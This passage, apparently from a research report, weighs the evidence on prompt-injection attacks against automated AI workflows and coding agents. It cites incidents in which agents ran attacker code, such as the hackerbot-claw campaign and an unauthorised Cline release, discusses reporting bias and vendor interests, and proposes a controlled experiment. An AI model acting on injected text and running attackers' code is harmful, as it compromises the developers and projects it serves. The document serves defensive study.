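Pipelines could have far more public incident reports than interactive assistants even if attacks succeed equally often against both. For example, if attackers target pipelines 1,000 times and assistants 100 times, and 5 percent of attacks on each succeed, there will be 50 successes against pipelines and 5 against assistants. If half of the successes against pipelines become public but only a tenth of those against assistants do, pipelines will have 50 times as many reports. These numbers are invented, but a gap in this direction is plausible because anyone can reach a public pipeline and its logs are often open to researchers, while conversations with an assistant are usually private.

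No published figures show how many AI workflows accept text from strangers or how often anyone attacks them. Hamsen and colleagues counted only the public workflows that use Anthropic's GitHub tool, and found more than 10,000. Even counts for a single campaign can be unreliable. Sharma writes in one passage that hackerbot-claw ran its code in at least four of seven targets, and in another that it did so in at least six. The Radware and November campaigns each affected about 3 percent of the projects they targeted, counting only confirmed cases. These are minimum success rates for attacks on workflows, and they don't measure how often a model accepts a false description.

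Disclosure is also selective. Researchers have little reason to publish failed attacks, and companies may keep quiet about successful ones. Outsiders learned about Cline's weakness because a researcher lost patience after five weeks. Many of the reports also come from companies that sell protection. Aikido recommends its own scanner in its article, and in its account of hackerbot-claw, StepSecurity repeatedly advertises a product that it says would have blocked the attacks. These interests affect which incidents get attention and how alarming they sound, but they don't make the reported facts false. Cline itself confirmed the unauthorised release.

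No report includes a comparison case in which a person approved the actions of the same agent, given the same text and permissions. Friendly Fire could supply one fairly easily, since both coding tools also have modes that ask before running commands. Researchers could give developers the altered library with a harmless program in it, randomly assign each developer to the automatic or asking mode, and count how often the program ran.
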